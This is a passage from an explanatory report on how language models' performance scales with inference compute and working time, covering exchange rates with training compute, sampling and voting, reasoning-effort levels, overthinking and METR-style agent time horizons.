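times its normal inference compute, where R = T/D. With M = 14, the multiple is about 258 for R = 0.16, 63 for R = 0.79 and 16 for R = 22. A model that will answer few questions can spend a great deal on each, because the savings from training have to cover fewer answers.

When R was low, the smaller model generally did better on easy and medium problems, and sometimes on those in the fourth difficulty band. The larger model did better on the hardest problems, and on many others when R was high. No method of using extra inference made much progress on the hardest problems.

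Several features of the test favoured the smaller model. Snell and colleagues used the correct answers to sort problems by difficulty for this comparison, and did not count the computation used for the 2,048 tries. The larger model was also given no extra thinking time. A developer who already had both models would want to know how they compare when both get extra time.

### Estimates for reasoning models

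*Inference Scaling and the Future of Training Compute Thresholds* (Ruiloba Portilla, 2026) compares published results for models with different amounts of training. To score 70% on GPQA Diamond, a set of difficult science questions, models in one band of training compute used 1.6 million tokens, while models in a band with ten times as much used 111,300. These counts differ by a factor of 14, although the post gives the difference as 1.4 orders of magnitude, which would be a factor of 25. On a test of reasoning over long documents, the factor was about 10.

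These figures are close to the factor of 15 for Hex, but they come from a much less controlled comparison. Ruiloba Portilla used averages for the highest-scoring models in each group, and those models also differed in design, training data and release date. Tokens can also take different amounts of computation. If the models with less training are smaller, each of their tokens takes less, and the exchange rate in computation is below 14.

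A cleaner comparison uses two OpenAI models released on the same day, gpt-oss-20b and gpt-oss-120b. The larger model used about nine times as much training compute and scored higher at every token budget. On SciCode, a test of scientific programming, it gained about five times as much from each additional token. On tau2-bench, a test of using tools to help customers, the smaller model gained more per token, perhaps because the tasks were easy enough for it. On hard tasks, training and thinking time can therefore be complements in the weaker sense, even where one can partly replace the other.

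### Where the exchange stops

The middle part of the Hex curve fits a rate model. A network with ten times the training plays as if it could search 15 times as fast. The Stockfish results fit only a looser version of the model, because the speed multiple grows with the length of the game. In the gpt-oss results, the multiple also depends on the task.

Once a model answers in a single pass, more training cannot reduce the number of passes. At the other end of the curve, more thinking eventually adds little, and no practical amount can make up for missing training. Ruiloba Portilla found such plateaus in models from every release period studied.

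As with the earlier pool of easy and very hard problems, this plateau may not be a ceiling. If a language model has a 1 in 10,000 chance of solving a hard problem on each attempt, it has only a 2.5% chance of solving it at least once in 256 attempts. The failures in Snell and colleagues' hardest band could reflect either a very low success rate or a true ceiling.

### One large model or many small ones

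Developers and forecasters need the exchange rate to compare one large model with many copies of a smaller one. Suppose a lab can train a small model with 10²⁴ operations or a large one with 10²⁵, and the small model needs 15 times as much compute per task as the large one to match its performance. Villalobos and Atkinson note that the compute for one inference is usually close to the square root of the training compute. For the large model, that is about 3 × 10¹² operations per token, or 3 × 10¹⁶ for a 10,000-token task. The small model takes 9 × 10²⁴ fewer operations to train but uses 4.4 × 10¹⁷ more on every task, so it requires less total compute for up to about 20 million tasks.

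The exchange rate also affects when a capability first appears. If the compute for the largest training runs grows fourfold a year, the large model arrives about 20 months after the small one. During those months, the small model could already match the large one's performance by using 15 times the inference compute. But hardware that could complete 1,500 tasks a day with the large model would complete only 100 with the small one. Villalobos and Atkinson expect AI companies to use these expensive, high-inference versions internally or sell them to a few customers, while offering cheaper versions to the public.

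Epoch AI's *train once deploy many ai and increasing returns* gives the example of a developer that spends 10²⁶ operations on training a model and the same on running copies of it. Another 10²⁶ would double output whether the developer used it to run twice as many copies or to train a better model. Epoch AI notes that this trade between training and running compute often works only over a few orders of magnitude.

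The choice also involves the trade-off between serial and parallel thinking discussed earlier. In an older Stockfish test, giving the program eight processing threads instead of one added 179 Elo, while giving one thread eight times as long added 218. *Faster and Better LLMs via Latency-Aware Test-Time Scaling* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) compared the two in a 32-billion-parameter language model on mathematics problems. Longer chains of reasoning used fewer tokens to reach a given accuracy, but a majority vote among parallel answers could reach it 1.6 times faster.

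## What extra reasoning adds to a language model's answers

The exchange rates in the last section compare models with different training. Someone who has already chosen a model can still decide how much it reasons about each question. One way to get more reasoning is to lengthen the model's chain of thought, and many developers offer settings such as low, medium and high that control this. Researchers can also extend the reasoning by adding the word "Wait" when the model is about to finish, or cut it short by inserting the marker that ends it. The other way to get more reasoning is to draw several separate answers to the same question and pick one.

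### Picking the right answer

Researchers call the share of questions with at least one correct sample "coverage". No method of choosing among the samples can score higher than this. A system can reach that limit if it can test every sample, as AlphaCode could when checking was easy, but most questions have no such check.

Suppose 1% of a model's sampled answers are right, and a checker accepts every right answer but also 5% of the wrong ones. With enough samples, at least one answer will almost certainly be right. But right answers make up only 0.01/(0.01 + 0.99 × 0.05), or about 17%, of those the checker accepts, so an accepted answer picked at random is right about 17% of the time, however many samples are drawn. The checker's errors set this limit, since the model can solve the problem.

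Majority voting needs no checker, but it works only if the right answer is the most common one. If 30% of samples are right and the rest are split evenly among seven wrong answers, a vote among 100 samples is right more than 99% of the time. If 30% are still right but 40% share one wrong answer, the same vote is right only about 11% of the time, and adding samples lowers that rate further. Zhao (2026) makes the same point about systematic errors in *From Approximation to Emergence*, a monograph on the theory of deep learning, and adds that extra computation helps most on problems that are hard to solve but easy to check.

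### Why coverage follows a power law

For a single question with success rate p, the chance that k samples all fail is (1 − p)^k, which shrinks exponentially as k grows. Across a whole test, however, Ellis-Mohr, Nayak and Varshney (2025) report in *A Theory of Inference Compute Scaling* that the share of unsolved questions in earlier experiments fell as a power of the number of samples. They cite work that explains this power law by differences between questions. When answers were chosen by voting or by a trained reward model, accuracy tended to level off.

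Suppose the share of questions with a success rate below x is x^a, for some positive number a. Averaging the chance of failure over all the questions gives

unsolved share = ∫₀¹ (1 − p)^k · a·p^(a−1) dp ≈ Γ(1 + a) · k^(−a),

where Γ(1 + a) is a constant close to 1 for the values of a used here. After k samples, the model has usually solved the questions with success rates well above 1/k and failed those well below it. The unsolved share is therefore close to the share of questions with success rates below 1/k, which is k^(−a).

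The table shows the unsolved share for a test where every question has a success rate of one-third, and for two mixed tests:

| Samples per question | Every question at 1/3 | Mixed, a = 0.5 | Mixed, a = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 67% | 67% | 91% |
| 10 | 1.7% | 27% | 75% |
| 100 | almost 0% | 8.8% | 60% |
| 1,000 | almost 0% | 2.8% | 48% |

The tests in the first two columns have the same score for a single sample, so that score alone is a poor guide to the value of taking a hundred. In the last column, the first three tenfold increases in samples raise the score by 16, 15 and 12 points. A plot of those results would look nearly logarithmic, although the underlying curve is a power law and the chance of failing each individual question falls exponentially.

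A better model can change this curve in two ways. Doubling the success rate on every hard question has the same effect as doubling the number of samples, as in the rate model. A better model may also have fewer questions with very low success rates, which raises a. If a rises from 0.5 to 0.6, the weaker model needs about 250 samples to match the stronger one's 100, and about 62,000 to match its 10,000. If some questions have a success rate of exactly zero, more samples don't help with them, and the curve levels off at their share of the test.

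### A chain of skills

Coverage treats each sample as a single draw. Ellis-Mohr and colleagues also model what happens inside a chain of thought, using a framework called directed stochastic skill search. A task requires m skills in a fixed order. At each step, the language model either picks the skill it needs next, with probability δ, or picks at random from M relevant skills. It therefore reaches the right skill with probability δ + (1 − δ)/M. It then applies that skill successfully with probability p, so the success rate per step is s = p[δ + (1 − δ)/M]. A failed step wastes tokens but doesn't undo earlier progress.

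If each step takes ω tokens and the budget is Ω tokens, the model can take n = Ω/ω steps. It completes the task if at least m of them succeed, so

accuracy = Σ C(n, i) · s^i · (1 − s)^(n−i), summed from i = m to n,

where C(n, i) is the number of ways to choose i steps out of n. Capability enters through s and thinking time through n.

For example, suppose a task needs four skills, with M = 6, δ = 0.4 and 100 tokens per step. A model then reaches the right skill half the time. A stronger model that applies that skill successfully 80% of the time has s = 0.4, and a weaker one that succeeds 40% of the time has s = 0.2.

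| Token budget | Steps | Accuracy, s = 0.4 | Accuracy, s = 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 400 | 4 | 2.6% | 0.2% |
| 800 | 8 | 41% | 5.6% |
| 1,600 | 16 | 93% | 40% |
| 3,200 | 32 | over 99% | 91% |
| 6,400 | 64 | over 99% | over 99% |

The stronger model needs m/s = 10 steps on average to finish, and the weaker one needs 20. With budgets above the minimum, the weaker model does about as well as the stronger one if it gets twice the tokens, so capability acts almost like a rate. At the minimum of 400 tokens, every step must succeed, so accuracy is s⁴ and halving s divides it by 16.

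Returns increase at first, then shrink. For the stronger model, the fourth step adds 2.6 points of accuracy, the sixth adds 9 and the eighth adds nearly 12, after which each step adds less. Splitting the budget among separate chains loses these gains. With 16 steps in total, the stronger model scores 93% using one chain, 65% using two chains of eight and 10% using four chains of four, even if a perfect checker picks the answer.

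A third strategy is to try several versions of each step and continue from one that works. In the formal model, this does no better than a single chain for a fixed number of tokens. But attention takes more computation per token as a chain gets longer, so several shorter branches can produce more tokens for the same computation. When attention accounts for most of the computation, b branches produce about √b times as many tokens. Ellis-Mohr and colleagues show that for a very weak language model with enough computation, branching multiplies the chance of success by about b^(m/2), where m is the number of skills. With four branches and four skills, that is a factor of 16. For a language model that rarely fails a step, the single chain is better. These results assume that a perfect checker examines every step.

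The S-shaped curve for a single task can become a straight line over a whole test. When m is large, accuracy on a task jumps from near 0 to near 1 once the number of steps, n, passes m/s. The test score is therefore roughly the share of tasks with m/s below n. If m/s is spread evenly on a logarithmic scale from 10 to 10,000 steps, each doubling of n in that range adds about 10 percentage points. In this case, the logarithmic returns come from the mix of tasks and don't show how reasoning works on any one of them.

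Ellis-Mohr and colleagues reproduce such lines for two commercial reasoning models, Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1, on the American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME). They chose rounded, plausible parameter values for the simulation, so the match shows that the framework can produce the observed pattern but doesn't test predictions made in advance.

When the framework includes training, a model's capability also limits its accuracy. A model can combine skills only if it learned them well enough to connect them, and extra reasoning steps cannot repair a missing connection. If γ is the chance that a given skill is connected to the rest, accuracy on a task that needs m skills cannot exceed γ^m. With γ = 0.9 and four skills, the limit is 66%, however many steps the model takes. The framework partly relaxes this limit by letting a model replace an advanced skill with a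 longer sequence of basic ones, so a weaker model may still succeed by taking more steps.

### Thinking levels as separate test takers

In *GIM*, Patel, Rezende and McClain (2026) gave 820 new problems to 22 current models, and ran 11 of them at several thinking levels, to measure the return to reasoning. The problems require little specialist knowledge but combine several kinds of reasoning. In one, a historian asks which building hosted a meeting described in a letter dated 1955. The letterhead has a ZIP code, but ZIP codes did not exist until 1963, so the meeting probably never took place.

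Patel and colleagues treated every model at every level as a separate test taker with its own ability θ. Their scoring model resembles van der Linden's equation for accuracy:

logit of the score on problem j = a_j(θ − b_j) + an adjustment for the judge + noise.

Here b_j is the problem's difficulty and a_j is how sharply it separates strong test takers from weak ones. The adjustment is needed because five language models did the grading and some were more lenient than others. A typical a_j is close to 1, so a gain of 0.69 in θ roughly doubles the ratio of points won to points lost on a typical problem. The estimated abilities were:

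| Model | Low | Medium | High | Extra high |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT 5.4 Pro | | 1.55 | 1.62 | 1.63 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 1.03 | 1.35 | 1.47 | |
| GPT 5.4 | 0.60 | 1.05 | 1.21 | 1.23 |
| Claude 4.6 Opus | 0.14 | 0.76 | 1.06 | |
| Claude 4.6 Sonnet | 0.20 | 0.60 | 0.85 | |
| GPT 5 | −0.04 | 0.36 | 0.58 | |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | −0.16 | −0.07 | 0.01 | |
| GPT 5.4 Mini | −0.76 | −0.13 | −0.02 | |
| Gemini 3.1 FL | −0.91 | −0.63 | −0.03 | |
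| Claude 4 Opus | −0.92 | −0.84 | −0.63 | |
| Claude 4.5 Haiku | −0.91 | −0.81 | −0.71 | |

Among the ten models with a low setting, moving from low to medium added 0.34 on average, and moving from medium to high added 0.22. Gemini 3.1 FL and Claude 4 Opus were the two exceptions, gaining more from the second step than from the first. Moving from high to extra high added almost nothing. For GPT 5.4 Pro it added 0.012, well within the margin of error.

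Low, medium and high are only labels, and the step from low to medium may not bring the same increase in tokens as the step from medium to high. If each level multiplies the tokens used by the same factor, shrinking gains mean that returns are worse than logarithmic on this scale. If the factor shrinks at higher levels, returns could still be logarithmic.

Claude 4.6 Opus scored slightly below Claude 4.6 Sonnet at the low reasoning level but well above it at high, so the ranking of two models can depend on how long they reason. More reasoning closed some gaps between models but not others. GPT 5 at high matched GPT 5.4 at low, but GPT 5.4 Mini at high, its highest setting in the test, was still far behind.

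The gains also varied by type of problem. From low to high reasoning effort, ability rose by about 0.8 on temporal reasoning problems, about 0.7 on planning and spatial problems, and around 0.34 on geography, biology and chemistry problems. This makes sense if longer reasoning can combine facts that a model has learned but rarely supplies missing ones. However, the categories overlap because a single problem often has several labels.

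Models also used more tokens on harder problems. Each additional logit of difficulty, b_j, multiplied token use by roughly the same factor. This resembles the exponential growth in computation with search depth, but the token counts include failed attempts, so they don't measure how much reasoning a problem required.

### How far a model gets and how many tokens it takes

A single ability score cannot show whether a better model solves harder problems or solves the same problems with fewer tokens. Laber, Shafi and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling of Capability and Efficiency at Inference Time in Large Reasoning Models*, estimated these two kinds of improvement separately. They tested five models with 1.5 billion to 70 billion parameters, each trained on the outputs of DeepSeek's larger R1 reasoning model. The four tasks were adding a list of numbers, checking whether brackets match, finding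 whether a string contains an odd or even number of ones, and looking up an item by its position in a list. They made each task harder by increasing the problem length n from 2 to 500, and generated 100 problems for each length.

They modelled the chance of a correct answer as

p(n) = p_∞ + (p₀ − p_∞)·e^(−n/ν),

where p₀ is the chance of success on the shortest problems, p_∞ is the chance that remains on very long ones and ν is the length over which performance decays. They used ν as their measure of capability. On addition, it rose from about 26 numbers for the smallest model to about 364 for the largest. Across the five models, ν grew in proportion to the number of parameters raised to the power 0.69, with a 95% interval from 0.53 to 0.85. Doubling a model's size therefore multiplied the length it could handle by about 1.6.

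Uncorrected errors would produce this exponential decay. If a model makes a mistake on each number with probability ε and never repairs it, its chance of getting the whole sum right is (1 − ε)^n, or about e^(−εn). A ν of 26 corresponds to an error rate of nearly 4% per number, and a ν of 364 to one of about 0.3%. Leaving errors uncorrected corresponds to the case in the skill-search model where the budget allows no failed steps. The DeepSeek models could write up to 75,000 tokens, which seems enough for many retries, so the results suggest that they often failed to notice or repair their mistakes.

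To measure efficiency, Laber and colleagues looked at the length of correct answers only. Length grew as a power of n. On the lookup task, doubling the list made answers about 1.4 to 1.5 times longer. Bigger models did not clearly need fewer tokens for a problem of a given length. On the lookup task, token use was proportional to model size raised to the power −0.03, with an interval from −0.32 to 0.25, which is consistent with no change. The other tasks showed at most weak effects, in both directions.

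In these experiments, capability determined how far a model could get but had little effect on how many tokens it took to get there. Under a pure rate model, the opposite would be true. The larger models used more computation on problems that all the models could solve, because each token from the 70-billion-parameter model takes roughly 47 times as much computation as one from the smallest.

The study varied the size of the model and the problem but let each model stop on its own, so it doesn't measure how much the same model would gain from reasoning for longer. Laber and colleagues note that the results come from one family of models and four simple tasks, and that the models were built on different base models that split text into tokens differently. Looking only at correct answers may also hide differences in efficiency, since a small model's correct answers may come from the easier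 problems at each length.

### Whether middling models gain the most

Zhao argues that extra computation helps most when a model has medium skill. A very weak model mostly repeats its failures, and a very strong one has little left to gain. Zhao offers this as a qualitative picture without proof or data, but the formula for repeated samples provides a test. With K samples and a perfect checker, the gain over a single sample is

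1 − (1 − p)^K − p.

This gain is zero at p = 0 and p = 1, and it is largest at p = 1 − K^(−1/(K−1)). The position of the peak therefore depends on K. It is at 50% for 2 samples, 23% for 10, 4.5% for 100 and 0.7% for 1,000. With 1,000 samples, a model that solves a problem only about once in 150 tries would gain more than one with a middling success rate.

The peak also depends on how one measures the gain. For ten samples:

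| Success rate with one sample | Success rate with ten | Gain in percentage points | Success rate multiplied by | Odds multiplied by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 9.6% | 8.6 | 9.6 | 10 |
| 10% | 65% | 55 | 6.5 | 17 |
| 23% | 93% | 70 | 4.0 | 42 |
| 50% | 99.9% | 50 | 2.0 | 1,023 |
| 90% | almost 100% | 10 | 1.1 | about 1 billion |

The mid-strength model gains most in percentage points, the weakest gains most relative to its starting score, and the strongest gains most in odds. In the skill-search model, the percentage-point gain is also largest for middling values of s. On the four-skill task, going from 8 steps to 16 adds 6 points when s = 0.1, 57 points when s = 0.35 and 1 point when s = 0.8.

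Patel and colleagues' results show no clear peak in the gain from extra reasoning as starting ability rises. Gemini 3.1 FL, Claude 4 Opus and Claude 4.5 Haiku all had abilities of about −0.91 at the low reasoning level, but moving to the high level added 0.88 for Gemini, 0.29 for Opus and 0.20 for Haiku. Claude 4.6 Opus started a full unit higher and gained the most, 0.92. Starting ability is evidently a poor guide to the value of more reasoning. The models may differ in how well their training prepared them to use long chains of reasoning, and in how many tokens each level allows. Abilities are also measured on a logit scale, on which the formula for repeated samples predicts that gains keep rising with ability.

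### When longer reasoning makes answers worse

None of the formulas so far allows a correct answer to become wrong. Zhou, Ling and colleagues (2026), in *When More Thinking Hurts*, tracked how answers changed as two open models with 32 billion parameters reasoned for longer. They forced the models to stop at every multiple of 500 tokens up to 16,000, adding "Wait" whenever one tried to finish early. On 60 AIME problems, the scores were:

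| Tokens | DeepSeek-R1-32B | s1-32B |
|---|---|---|
| 500 | 28.2% | 24.8% |
| 2,000 | 37.8% | 33.2% |
| 4,000 | 46.5% | 41.8% |
| 8,000 | 53.8% | 47.1% |
| 12,000 | 55.8% | 47.6% |
| 16,000 | 54.9% | 45.8% |

For DeepSeek's model, doubling the budget from 2,000 to 4,000 tokens added 8.7 points, and doubling it again to 8,000 added 7.3. The next doubling, to 16,000, added only 1.1, because the score peaked at 12,000 and then declined slightly. On the 198 science questions in GPQA Diamond, the same model peaked at 55.6% with 10,000 tokens and fell to 53.1% with 16,000.

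A simple model shows how such a decline can start. Suppose that in each extra stretch of reasoning, a model corrects a wrong answer with probability g and abandons a right one with probability l. If its current accuracy is A, the change in accuracy is

(1 − A)·g − A·l,

which is negative once A exceeds g/(g + l). With g = 10% and l = 1%, that threshold is 91%. More reasoning would then lower the score on an easy set where the model is already 95% right, and raise it on a hard set where it is 40% right, even though it is ten times as likely to correct a given error as to introduce one.

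Zhou and colleagues found the pattern this predicts when they sorted 500 mathematics problems into five levels of difficulty. The best budget was 1,000 tokens for the easiest level and 7,500 for the hardest. Losses began to outnumber gains at about 2,000 tokens on the two easiest levels and at about 8,000 on the hardest. On the AIME problems, this happened at about 5,000 tokens for s1 and 7,000 for DeepSeek's model.

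In one combinatorics problem, DeepSeek's model had the correct answer, 220, after 4,000 tokens. By 8,000 tokens it had rechecked the boundary cases, concluded that it had overcounted, and changed the answer to 198. The researchers read 80 cases where a right answer became wrong. In 54 of them, the model explicitly reconsidered the correct answer and rejected it. In another 16, it tried a different method and made a mistake.

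The counts of changed answers are hard to reconcile with the scores. From 12,000 tokens onwards, Zhou and colleagues list 24 changes from wrong to right and 79 from right to wrong. That should be a net loss of 55 correct answers out of 60, but the reported accuracy fell by only 0.9 percentage points, or about half a problem. The counts therefore cannot come from a single set of 60 answers, and at best they roughly indicate which kind of change was more common. The drop in the AIME score is also very small for a test of this size.

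Forcing a model to continue may itself cause errors. To check this, Zhou and colleagues looked at 312 answers where DeepSeek's model had written more than 8,000 tokens without being forced, and found that accuracy again fell with length. But a model tends to write more when a problem is hard, just as chess players spend longer on difficult positions. Longer answers would therefore be less accurate even if the extra reasoning always helped.

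Errors can also accumulate within a single chain. Ellis-Mohr and colleagues discuss a formula by Wu and colleagues for a problem that a model splits into T steps. In a simplified form, the chance of success is

(1 − σ)^T · (1 − E/T)^T,

where σ is the chance of asking the wrong sub-question at each step and E/T is the chance of answering a sub-question wrongly, which falls as the steps get smaller. With σ = 0.01 and E = 1, success is 25% with two steps, 32% with eight and 22% with fifty. Here capability and the best thinking time are linked, because a model with a lower σ can use more steps before the errors outweigh the benefit.

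The newer models that Patel and colleagues tested showed no overall harm from higher thinking levels. Each step up raised estimated ability, though only slightly at the top, and between the low and high levels the models improved on average on every type of problem common enough to analyse. But Zhou and colleagues pushed models past the point where they would have stopped, whereas Patel and colleagues used settings that developers provide. An average gain can also hide easy problems on which the models did worse.

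The results also depend on how failures are counted. Patel and colleagues excluded responses that were empty or cut short, which became more common with long reasoning. When they counted those failures as zeros, GPT 5.4's average score fell from 0.620 at high reasoning effort to 0.616 at extra high, although its estimated ability rose slightly. Someone who needs an answer every time would have done slightly better with less reasoning.

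## People and AI agents on tasks that last hours

A language model with access to tools can write a program, run it, read the results and try again. Developers call such a system an agent, and it can work on one task for hours or days. People can work that long too, so researchers can give both the same task and compare how much each gains from more time.

### Rating an AI by human time

Richard Ngo, an AI researcher, proposed a scale for this comparison in *Clarifying and predicting AGI*. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) usually means a machine that does most intellectual work at least as well as people. Ngo replaces this yes-or-no test with a length of time. A system is a t-AGI if it outperforms most experts at most kinds of mental work when each expert gets time t per task. A one-second AGI would beat experts at recognising objects in pictures or judging whether a sentence is grammatical,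 and a one-minute AGI would beat them at answering questions about a short text. *What is the t-AGI framework?* describes an extension to groups, in which a (t, n)-AGI beats n experts working together for time t.

A single value of t can describe a system only if its advantage over people shrinks as the time allowed increases. Suppose a person's odds of success after t hours are t/8, while an agent quickly solves half the tasks and never solves the others, so its success rate is 0.5(1 − e^(−t)). The agent leads 43% to 20% at two hours, they tie at 50% at eight hours, and the person leads 80% to 50% at 32 hours. On these tasks, the agent is roughly an eight-hour AGI. If the agent instead had the person's success curve but worked twice as fast, it would lead at every time allowance, and t would have no upper limit.

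In 2024, METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems, found a crossing of this kind with RE-Bench, which gave people and agents the same machine-learning research tasks. The best agents did better than people with a budget of two hours, but people were slightly ahead at eight hours and clearly ahead at 32 hours. *Long-Horizon Scaling* (Zheng, Chen and colleagues, 2026) notes that RE-Bench scored agents on the best of k attempts. The comparison therefore mixes longer thinking with more attempts, which earlier sections showed can have very different returns. The agents also used models that are now two years old, so the crossing point for current agents could be much later.

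### What the time horizon measures

METR's later measure, the time horizon, uses human time to describe how difficult a task is. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains the method. METR pays skilled professionals to attempt tasks in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and usually takes the geometric mean of their successful times as the length of the task. Each AI agent then makes six attempts at every task. METR fits a logistic regression that predicts the agent's chance of success from the logarithm of the human time. We can write the fitted curve as

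odds of success = (H/h)^b,

where h is the human time for the task, H is the length at which the agent succeeds half the time, and b is how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. H is the 50% time horizon. The 80% horizon is the length at which the odds are 4, which is H/4^(1/b).

For example, an agent with H = 4 hours and b = 1 succeeds on 80% of one-hour tasks, 50% of four-hour tasks and 20% of 16-hour tasks, so its 80% horizon is one hour. With b = 0.5, the 50% horizon would still be four hours, but the 80% horizon would be only 15 minutes.

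In the first rate model, the odds of success were a·t/d, where a was capability, t was thinking time and d was difficulty. In METR's curve with b = 1, h replaces d and H replaces the product a·t. A higher H could come from a more capable model, more thinking, or both. METR doesn't separate them, because its measure describes the task, not how long the agent works. Agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete. To measure the return to an agent's thinking time, METR would have to run the same model on the same tasks with several different budgets.

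The measure also excludes tasks that are long only because they contain many short ones. METR would count 1,000 one-hour mathematics problems as a one-hour task done 1,000 times, since 1,000 people could share the work. Its typical long task is closer to debugging a complex system, where each fix reveals new problems that only someone who knows what has already been tried can understand. So a longer horizon is partly evidence of better serial thinking.

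When a model succeeds on half the tasks of a given length, its chance of success can still vary widely from task to task. METR estimated the horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5 at 2 hours 17 minutes and examined its results on tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours. GPT-5 succeeded on every attempt at about a third of the tasks, failed on every attempt at another third, and had mixed results on the rest. Repeated attempts with a reliable checker could raise its score towards two-thirds.

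Another way to study the role of thinking is to prevent the model from writing out its reasoning. *Estimating GPT-6 Astra's no-CoT Time Horizon* did this with OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and estimated that its 50% horizon was probably 15 to 40 minutes. The estimate is rough because Astra solved nearly all the tasks. The tasks also differ from METR's, so comparing this horizon with METR's doesn't measure the return to written reasoning.

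### How far to trust current horizons

In January 2026, METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* put the 50% horizon at 214 minutes for GPT-5 and 320 minutes for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5. Its new set of tasks raised the estimate for GPT-5 by 55% and lowered the estimates for two versions of GPT-4 by 35% and 57%, though the models hadn't changed. A correction in March lowered the estimates for recent models by up to 20%.

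In May, METR added an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, with a horizon of at least 16 hours. METR warned that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with its current tasks. When a model succeeds on almost every task, METR has little data on the task length at which its success rate would fall to 50%. METR also did not consider the figures it published in June for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol robust.

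METR updated its evaluations again in November with Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues' *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (2026). According to *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), Newsroom America's summary of an MIT Technology Review report, the update added much longer and more open-ended tasks. Some capabilities were still growing exponentially, but models did worse on tasks that required judgment. For example, METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its staff considered none of them useful. A model's horizon therefore depends on the kind of work as well as its length.

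Each tenfold increase in the time a task takes humans may not add the same amount of difficulty for an AI. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Fithian (2026) reanalysed results from 228 tasks and 26 AI systems, allowing difficulty to rise at different rates over different ranges of human time. Difficulty barely changed between 2 and 30 minutes, but elsewhere it rose almost linearly with the logarithm of time. Moving from a horizon of 3 minutes to one of 30 minutes was therefore much easier than moving from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases. A rapid rise in the horizon could reflect a range of task lengths over which difficulty changes unusually little, as well as rapid progress in AI.

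The human times are uncertain too. METR's averages leave out people who failed, so the listed times may understate how hard the tasks are. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, found that accounting for failed human attempts raised the models' horizons by 28% to 47%. A systematic error as large as the typical difference between people would shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. But the horizons' doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis, because an error that multiplies all the horizons by the same number doesn't affect their growth rate. The trend would be affected if METR hired stronger people for the harder tasks, and the analysis could not rule this out.

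Performance on real work may also differ from performance on self-contained test tasks. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates how often agents complete the company's research tasks without help. From March to October 2026, success rose from 23% to 46% on tasks estimated to take a person two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% on tasks estimated to take four to eight hours. Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* argues that such data show much shorter horizons than METR's chart does. Naam also finds that OpenAI's internal horizon at 80% success grew much more slowly from June to October than in forecasters' extrapolations.

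Under METR's formula, the same progress can look rapid at the 50% level and almost absent at the 80% level. Curves through the geometric midpoints of OpenAI's two bands give a 50% horizon of about 50 minutes in March and 2.2 hours in October, a doubling every five months. The 80% horizon rose only from about 13 minutes to 16 minutes, because b fell from about 1.0 to 0.66. However, two points determine each curve exactly, and the 80% horizons lie far below the range OpenAI measured.

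### Giving the same agent more hours

To find the return to an agent's time, researchers need to measure its performance at several points. *Long-Horizon Analog Design Bench* (2026) does this with 50 circuit-design tasks. Extending the limit from two hours to six raised the pass rates of five model configurations by 14 to 20 percentage points. The choice of harness, the software that connects a model to its tools, mattered less with more time. With GPT-5.6 Sol at its maximum reasoning effort, pass rates across five harnesses ranged from 56% to 72% after two hours and from 80% to 86% after six.

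The benchmark also compared five levels of reasoning effort for the same model and harness. At the maximum level, four extra hours raised the pass rate from 72% to 82%. The next level down gained six percentage points, and the three lower levels gained nothing. Reasoning effort and working time were therefore complements in the weaker sense, since more effort at each step increased the gain from extra hours.

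At the lowest level, every run that was still unsuccessful at the six-hour limit had made its last change to the circuit within the first hour. These runs' flat score measures the return to a longer deadline, which can be zero even if more work on the circuit would have helped.

*AutoLab* (2026), a benchmark of long research and engineering tasks, identifies persistence as the main predictor of success. Claude Opus 4.6 led by a wide margin after repeatedly testing and revising its work, while most other leading models stopped too soon or used up their budgets without submitting an answer. Persistence may be partly a result of capability, though, since a weaker agent may stop because it can't find any more improvements to make. The link between persistence and success therefore doesn't show how much weaker agents would gain from being made to continue.

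### A law relating capability and working time

Zheng and colleagues looked for a formula that uses the capability of an agent's model to predict how the agent's score grows with time. They used results from AutoLab and a second benchmark, EdgeBench, whose tasks include writing formal proofs, playing games and building software. Their main analysis covers ten model versions and 71 tasks in ten categories, with four or five models in each category.

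Each run has a time budget, and τ is the fraction of it that has passed. The researchers record the best verified score so far at several checkpoints, the first at time τ₀. In each category, they average the scores over the tasks. If q is a model's predicted average on a scale from 0 to 1, then

q/(1 − q) = e^A · (τ/τ₀)^κ.

The term e^A is the odds of the score at the first checkpoint, and κ measures how strongly the odds respond to time. These odds are a transformation of the average score rather than the probability of success, because many of the tasks award partial credit. Each doubling of time multiplies the odds by 2^κ, which adds 0.69κ to the logit, so returns are logarithmic on the logit scale.

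Both A and κ depend on the model's capability, which Zheng and colleagues estimate from its results on 29 other benchmarks. They combine those results into five principal components, which are weighted sums chosen to preserve as much of the variation between models as possible. The first rises with the score on every benchmark, and the second contrasts tasks that require using tools with tests of knowledge and reasoning. If z is a model's list of five component values, then in each category

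A = a + w·z and κ = (b + v·z)/ln(1/τ₀).

Each category has its own constants a and b and weights w and v, which are the same for every model. Because w and v are separate, a strength that raises a model's first score need not raise its return to more time. In formal mathematics, for instance, Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 started with similar scores but then diverged.

Suppose two agents both score 30% after two hours, one with κ = 0.25 and the other with κ = 1:

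| Hours worked | Score, κ = 0.25 | Score, κ = 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 30% | 30% |
| 4 | 34% | 46% |
| 8 | 38% | 63% |
| 12 | 40% | 72% |

The first doubling of time adds 4 points for one agent and 16 for the other. With κ = 1, the odds are proportional to time, as in the first rate model. The actual agents gained much less. Their average score across the ten categories rose from 38.3 to 44.9 as working time increased by a factor of 2.5 on AutoLab and 3 on EdgeBench. This gain corresponds to a κ of roughly 0.25 to 0.3.

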